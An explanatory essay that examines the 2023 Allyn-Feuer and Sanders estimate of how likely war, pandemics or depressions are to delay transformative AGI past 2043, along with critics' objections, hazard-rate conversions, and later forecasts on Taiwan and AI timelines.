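In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, estimated how likely a war, a pandemic or a depression was to hold AI back for years. They did this as part of a forecast that put the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 at 0.4%. They defined the term as AI that could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less.

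Allyn-Feuer and Sanders got this figure by multiplying the chances of ten things that they thought all had to happen. Five were technical, such as inventing good enough algorithms and building cheap robots. The other five were avoiding different kinds of "derailments". They gave a 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war, 90% by pandemics and 95% by severe depressions, and made separate estimates for regulation and for delays that AI itself might cause.

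The forecast dates from a time when GPT-4 was new, TSMC had not yet begun making advanced chips in Arizona, and companies were spending far less on data centres. But it is still a useful starting point because it puts all three dangers on the same scale.

### What counts as a derailment

A derailment here is a delay that pushes transformative AGI past 2043, so whether a shock counts depends on how much time there was to spare. A three-year delay from a war would be a derailment if transformative AGI would otherwise arrive in 2042, but not if it would otherwise arrive in 2035. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the technology would barely be ready by 2043, if at all, so their estimates of the chance of derailment are higher than an optimist's would be.

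Sanders said that most wars, pandemics and depressions would not delay transformative AGI past 2043. He and Allyn-Feuer considered only the most severe events, then assumed that a good fraction of those would do no lasting harm either. For example, they put the chance of a severe depression at about 0.5% a year, or about 10% over 20 years. Their 5% chance of derailment by depression therefore implies that about half of severe depressions would cause such a delay.

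Their figure for war rests largely on the possibility that China invades Taiwan. They thought war was more likely to disrupt a world close to transformative AGI than an ordinary one. They expected such a world to face less danger from natural pandemics but more from engineered ones.

The chance of avoiding all three derailments is

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.60,

which leaves a 40% chance of at least one. Most of this comes from war. Without it, the chance would be about 15%.

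### What the critics said

Sanders answered many objections to the estimate in a long online discussion. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, did not understand what event the 70% for war referred to. A war over Taiwan would make AGI harder to build, but other things could make up for it. He compared the method to claiming that the sum of five random numbers has a 1 in 32 chance of being above average because each number has to be above average. The true chance is a half, since one high number can make up for several low ones. Similarly, a laboratory that could not buy new chips might still finish on time if its methods improved faster than expected.

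Sanders replied that the 70% already allows for this, because it is the chance of avoiding a delay past 2043, not the chance of avoiding a war. That is a fair answer to part of the complaint, but Christiano also argued that anyone who lists what could slow AI down should also list what could speed it up.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, added three "rerailments" to the estimate, extreme events that would push AI forward: an international race, an expensive but brilliant AI that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that greatly increases funding for the field. If each has a 5% chance of putting AI development back on course, the overall chance of transformative AGI by 2043 rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Sanders agreed that including such events was very reasonable and led to much higher estimates.

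A war could even speed up AI research, as the Second World War did for radar. Erich Grunewald, who also took part in the discussion, guessed that an invasion of Taiwan had a 20% chance of making transformative AGI by 2043 more likely. He thought the chance was higher if the war began by about 2030, and close to zero if it began in 2041.

Ngo's objection to the war figure is harder to answer. Each of the ten figures is supposed to assume that the earlier steps succeed, and one of those steps is a massive increase in chip production. If the world builds that many chip factories, Taiwan will probably matter less. Ngo thought a 30% chance of derailment by war was reasonable if the chip supply stayed concentrated in Taiwan, but not if production was growing on that scale. Sanders called this "a great criticism" and said that he and Allyn-Feuer might have relied too much on where the factories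 were in 2023. However, the supply could stay concentrated even as it grows, because TSMC could build most of its new factories in Taiwan.

Ngo also complained that the order of the steps was unclear. If the technical steps succeed first, and only just before 2043, a war or a pandemic has hardly any time to derail anything. The figures make more sense if they describe a world on course to succeed, where the risk runs for the whole 20 years. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted pandemics that people might create with the help of advanced AI, which seems to assume that the AI already exists. Sanders replied that they did mean a world on course to succeed, and that it would have more expensive or uneven AGI for quite some time before it had transformative AGI.

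Grunewald thought a 50% chance that a severe depression would derail transformative AGI was too high, and guessed 10% instead. He saw no slowdown after past financial crises in published papers, patent applications, the size of AI models or the strength of chess programs. But he thought cuts in capital spending might matter more once the leading models became extremely expensive. They are now that expensive, so the record of earlier crises is less reassuring.

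Some of these disagreements affect the 40% total more than others. Cutting the risk from depressions from 5% to 1%, as Grunewald's guess implies, lowers the total only to 38%, while halving the risk from war lowers it to 27%.

### From 20 years to four

A risk of 40% over 20 years sounds alarming, but few laboratories or governments plan that far ahead. To find the risk over a shorter period, we can convert it to a hazard rate, the chance that the event occurs in a given year if it has not occurred before. If the hazard rate h is the same every year, the chance of getting through all 20 years is (1 − h)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.60 gives

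h = 1 − 0.60^(1/20) = 0.025, or 2.5% a year.

| Cause of derailment | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 1.8% | 6.9% | 16% | 30% |
| Pandemic | 0.5% | 2.1% | 5% | 10% |
| Depression | 0.3% | 1.0% | 3% | 5% |
| At least one | 2.5% | 9.8% | 23% | 40% |

So the same estimate that gives a 40% risk by 2043 gives about 10% over four years.

The risk is unlikely to be spread this evenly, however. AI progress may make war more likely, if governments come to fear what a rival could do with a much more capable system. It may also make engineered pandemics more likely, as the biosecurity experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected. If the yearly risk started at zero and rose steadily for 20 years, with the total still at 40%, the risk would be only about 2% in the first four years and about 17% in the last four. If AI advances faster than Allyn-Feuer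 and Sanders expected, the years of highest risk will also come sooner.

However, the table probably understates the chance of a serious interruption in the next few years. An early shock leaves time to recover before 2043, so it often would not count as a derailment even if it stopped important work for a year or two. A depression, for example, was about twice as likely to happen as to cause a derailment.

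### Current forecasts for Taiwan

American officials now think China is unlikely to invade Taiwan before 2028, according to an October 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *US officials deem Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely before 2028, sources say*. One reason is that anti-corruption purges have left only two working members on the seven-member commission that commands the Chinese army, according to Centrum.cz's *Washington už nevěří na invazi na Tchaj-wan v roce 2027* (2026). China's leaders are also waiting for Taiwan's presidential election in 2028. If the Democratic Progressive Party wins a fourth term in a row, they may conclude that waiting will never bring a friendlier government, and become more willing to use force.

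The year 2027 became famous because William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that China's army had orders to be ready for an invasion of Taiwan by then. Centrum.cz points out that this was a target for readiness, not a date for an attack. The Bulgarian article *F-16 като на България дойдоха в Тайван* cites the US intelligence agencies' view that Chinese officials consider a landing extremely difficult and likely to fail, especially if the United States intervenes.

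These judgements are verbal, so we cannot put them straight into the table. But they suggest a war risk that is low at first and then rises. Suppose it is 0.5% in 2027 and 3% in each of the next three years. The risk over the four years is then

1 − 0.995 × 0.97³ = 9%,

compared with 7% if it is spread evenly. A quiet 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that the danger had passed.

The officials' view also covers only an invasion, not a blockade. Chinese forces practised blockading important ports in a large exercise in December 2025.

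### Current forecasts for advanced AI

How long AI research is exposed to a shock depends on which milestone it has to reach. In July 2026, the estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the arrival of a "weakly general" AI was August 2028. Such an AI is a single system that can, among other things, hold a convincing conversation, do well on a university entrance test in mathematics and play an old video game. The estimate for a stronger system, which must also pass a longer conversation test and assemble a model car, was October 2032.

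The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) used a harder test, requiring AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If they did, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) in 2047.

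If the risk of a derailing shock is 2.5% a year from the end of 2026, the chance of one occurring would be about 4% by August 2028, 14% by October 2032 and 45% by 2050. People who expect advanced AI soon therefore have less reason to think that a war or a crash will delay it, even if they assume the same yearly risk as everyone else. The comparison is rough because the forecasters may already have allowed for such shocks in their dates.

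### When one shock causes another

Multiplying 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95 is correct only if each figure takes account of the others. The 90% for pandemics, for example, must be the chance of avoiding derailment by a pandemic in a world that has avoided derailment by war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders intended their figures that way, but it is hard to imagine such a world and judge its risks.

If someone instead estimates each risk separately, the total depends on how much the risks overlap. Risks of 30%, 10% and 5% add up to 45% if no two shocks happen together. If pandemics and depressions halt AI research only when a war does too, the total is 30%. The figure of 40% comes from treating the three risks as independent.

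One shock can cause another. Troops brought plague into Italy in 1629, and a war over Taiwan would probably cause share prices to collapse. Such links mainly make it more likely that several shocks arrive together. Suppose there is a 30% chance over 20 years of a war that derails AI research, and a 5% chance of a severe depression with some other cause. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is 1.5%. If half of such wars also bring on a depression, the chance of both rises to about 16%. The chance of at least one of the two shocks is 33.5% in either case, because the extra depressions happen only where there is already a war.

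Two shocks together could delay research much longer than either alone. After a war, governments and companies would need a great deal of money to replace Taiwan's chip factories, and a depression would make that money hard to raise.

### Weeks, years or decades

The length of a delay depends mostly on what people have to rebuild. The following groups are rough, and the same kind of event can belong in more than one of them:

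| Probable delay | What has to be rebuilt | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks or months | Very little: staff return to work, and companies restore data from copies or rent other computers | A short quarantine of Taiwan; a pandemic like COVID-19; a fall in share prices like that of autumn 2026 |
| One year to several | Chip factories, large data centres, skilled teams or investors' confidence | An invasion of Taiwan; a crash as deep as that of 2000–02; a pandemic several times worse than that of 1918 |
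| Decades | Most of these at once, with too few people or too little money to do it | A pandemic like the Black Death; a nuclear war between great powers |

Even a delay of several years need not stop research. Two years without new chips might set progress back by only about one year, as long as researchers kept finding better methods. In the worst cases, though, laboratories might have no electricity, and research could stop altogether.

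A rare but very long delay can matter as much as a fairly likely short one. A 10% chance of losing two years and a 1% chance of losing 20 years both amount to an average loss of 0.2 years. The two risks still differ, because research would almost certainly resume after two years, while after 20 many of the people who knew how to do it would have retired or died.

Some laboratories will very probably be delayed by weeks or months by 2030. The 2023 estimate of 10% is still a reasonable guess for the chance of a delay of a year or more across the whole field. The officials' view of Taiwan makes 10% look a little high for 2027, but the 1% share for depressions now looks too low because AI companies have borrowed so heavily since 2023.

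A delay of decades is much less likely, at least from disease. The biosecurity experts were forecasting epidemics that kill 100,000 people, whereas one that killed the same share of people as the Black Death would cause more than three billion deaths. This section has no comparable figure for nuclear war, which may be the larger part of the risk.
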